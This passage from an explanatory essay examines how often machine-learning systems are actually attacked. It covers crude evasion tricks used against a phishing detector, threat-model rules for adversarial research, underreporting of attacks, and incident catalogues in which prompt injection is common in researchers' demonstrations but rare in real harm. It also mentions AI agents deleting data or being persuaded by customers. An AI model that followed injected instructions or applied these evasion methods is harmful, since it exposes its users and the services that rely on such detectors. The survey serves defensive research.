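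Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and newer work hasn't updated their figures. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes new interviews with industry professionals, but none of its four hypotheses concerns how often attacks happen. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collects what the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks. Mastercard, for example, warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that an AI system reads. GE Vernova requires its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning. A company can take such precautions without ever having been attacked, so they don't show how common attacks are.

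### Cheap tricks against a phishing detector

Many research papers on evasion use gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to push the model's answer furthest in the wrong direction. Calculating gradients exactly requires the model's parameters, and estimating them usually takes many queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals seldom use them because simple tricks from their own trade work well enough. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious pattern, rather than optimizing an attack.

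Their main evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which checks images of web pages for brand logos, login forms and similar features. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most targeted websites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The others were just unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

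The 100 phishing pages used crude methods. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped something, and 16 left the name out. One misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to defeat text recognition, and spammers misspell words for the same reason.

This is good evidence that simple tricks have some success against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't tell from a finished page how its author made it. They also looked only at pages that had made the detector uncertain. The detector would have confidently passed any page that fooled it completely, and no analyst would have seen that page. An attacker who computed gradients would be aiming for that result, so the best attacks were the least likely to be in the sample. Checking a random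 selection of the pages that the detector had passed would be a fairer test. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

A phisher who gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people, using 28 of the 100 pages. People recognized these pages as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the crude tricks had a price. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page themselves, and three of the four deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. Real phishers could apparently have done better with a little more care. (Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 or so uncertain pages as phishing that the detector had missed, which overstates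 the original finding.)

Apruzzese and colleagues also explain why a perfect attack on one model may be wasted effort. Facebook's spam defences check first for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally for forbidden content. A spammer whose image would fool the content classifier can still be caught at any earlier stage, and usually can't tell which.

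In a 2021 contest, people altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners relied on their knowledge of web code. They had planned to build a copy of the detectors to practise on, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries in a contest that rewarded using few. The team with almost 10,000 queries had probably automated its search and done little work by hand. If a real service doesn't limit attempts, automation may well take less effort.

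The economic argument is therefore strongest for systems that outsiders can't inspect or test freely. It is much weaker for a program that anyone can download and search for weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for software that detects network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese's work rather than new incidents.

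### What an attacker is free to do

Research can also misjudge what attackers need. In 2018 many papers proposed defences against an attacker who receives an image and may change it only slightly, often imperceptibly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that these rules didn't match any real security problem they could identify. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and which actions are available. They also wanted to know whether the attacker or the defender moves first, because a defender who has already seen an attack can train on examples of it.

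One example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Real pirates do this by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. They have no reason to be subtle, since their viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with the altered picture.

The same questions separate the cases in earlier sections. A spammer can write anything that still contains the sales pitch, while a phisher's page also has to look genuine to the victim. Claudius's customers could type anything, however absurd, because it only had to work on Claudius. A defence against tiny changes to the input would not have helped in any of these cases, so a model's score on a test of such changes is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will exploit it.

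### Exploits that nobody reports

The numbers might be low because victims don't notice exploits or don't talk about them. There is some evidence for both. In the 2020 interviews, 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues added that security analysts couldn't see what was happening inside these systems. Such an organization could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary error.

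Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, found few public reports of real attacks on AI, and those reports left out crucial information about the company and the system. They combined earlier reports with new ones they had collected, for a total of 32 incidents. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give some reasons why so few attacks are reported. A company may be unable to explain a weakness without revealing data or a model it wants to keep secret, and it is often unclear who is responsible for fixing the problem. The EU's AI Act requires reports of some incidents, but those reports cover the harm and not how an attacker caused it.

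The anonymous survey partly tests the idea that companies keep quiet, because anonymity removes much of their reason to. Nine of the 24 people who reported a circumvention still gave no usable details. Even if all nine had been hiding attacks on machine learning, the total would rise from 5 to 14, still only about 10% of the sample.

Surveys miss attacks that respondents never noticed, which is the more serious gap. These hidden exploits are also likely to differ from the famous ones, because people who make money from a trick have reason to keep it secret, while pranksters want theirs to be seen. J.C. Penney's bought links kept working through the Christmas season, until a newspaper looked into them. The public record therefore probably contains too many pranks and too few frauds, but the number of frauds is unknown.

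### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts reflect the reports' vocabulary more than the frequency of such exploits, since a journalist writing about traffic cones on robotaxis is unlikely to use either phrase.

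Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents. As of June 2025, the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000 entries (one entry can cover several reports), and MITRE had 31 case studies. Both draw on research papers and news coverage, so they include an exploit only if someone has published something about it. The collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count some cases, such as Tay, several times. The comparison separates attacks on AI from ethical failures and from attacks that use AI, but it doesn't separate permitted actions from break-ins. There seems to be no count of how many entries involve only actions any user is allowed to take.

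The closest thing to a count of such exploits is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents compiled from reports published between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers used language models to search for cases in which an agent had done something harmful through a tool, such as deleting files or sending money, and to check each report against a more detailed source. Of 253 records, 76 needed correcting. Two were contradicted by their sources. In one, the headline attributed the deletion of a Swedish television series to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error. The final catalogue has 199 incidents, most of which fall into two groups.

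| Type of incident | Total | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 88 | 76 |

At most 10 of the 72 incidents with real harm can therefore be exploits, and some of those may have involved actions that weren't permitted. The figure of 10 is also uncertain, because when another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it disagreed with the original labels about whether six of them involved an attacker.

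Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations and 3% of the real harm. Few criminals may have tried it yet, or some injections may have gone unnoticed. The demonstrated injections mostly disclosed data, which an owner may never discover, whereas the most common real harm was lost data, which an owner soon notices. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents and ran five current models on them. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 0% to 28% of the prompt injection sessions and in 20% to 31% of the sessions without an attacker. Current models therefore resist injected instructions somewhat better than they avoid ordinary hazards, but the difference is far too small to explain why 62 incidents had no attacker and only two were injections.

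The catalogue attributes only one of its 199 incidents to someone persuading an agent in conversation. Customers persuaded Claudius many times in its first month, but a catalogue might record the whole month as one incident or leave it out. This one also excludes chatbots that only talk, so neither Tay nor the chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar would have qualified, regardless of when the incidents happened.

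Incidents rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. Neither increase shows that agents became more dangerous to use, because people may have been using them far more.

A simple formula shows how little a count reveals by itself. If $E$ exploits happen, victims notice a share $n$ of them, and a share $p$ of those reach a public record, the number on record is

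$$R = E \times n \times p$$

Suppose a database lists 10 exploits. If victims notice half of all exploits and a fifth of those become public, the true total is 100. If victims notice 1 in 100 and a tenth of those become public, it is 10,000. Nobody has measured either fraction for deployed learning systems. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times people used the systems.

Figures for cost are even scarcer. Bieringer and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime did $8 trillion of damage worldwide in 2023, but they attribute most of it to conventional security problems and give no figure for attacks on AI. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet, but they list it among the incidents that had no attacker. The hazard was an amount given in the wrong unit.
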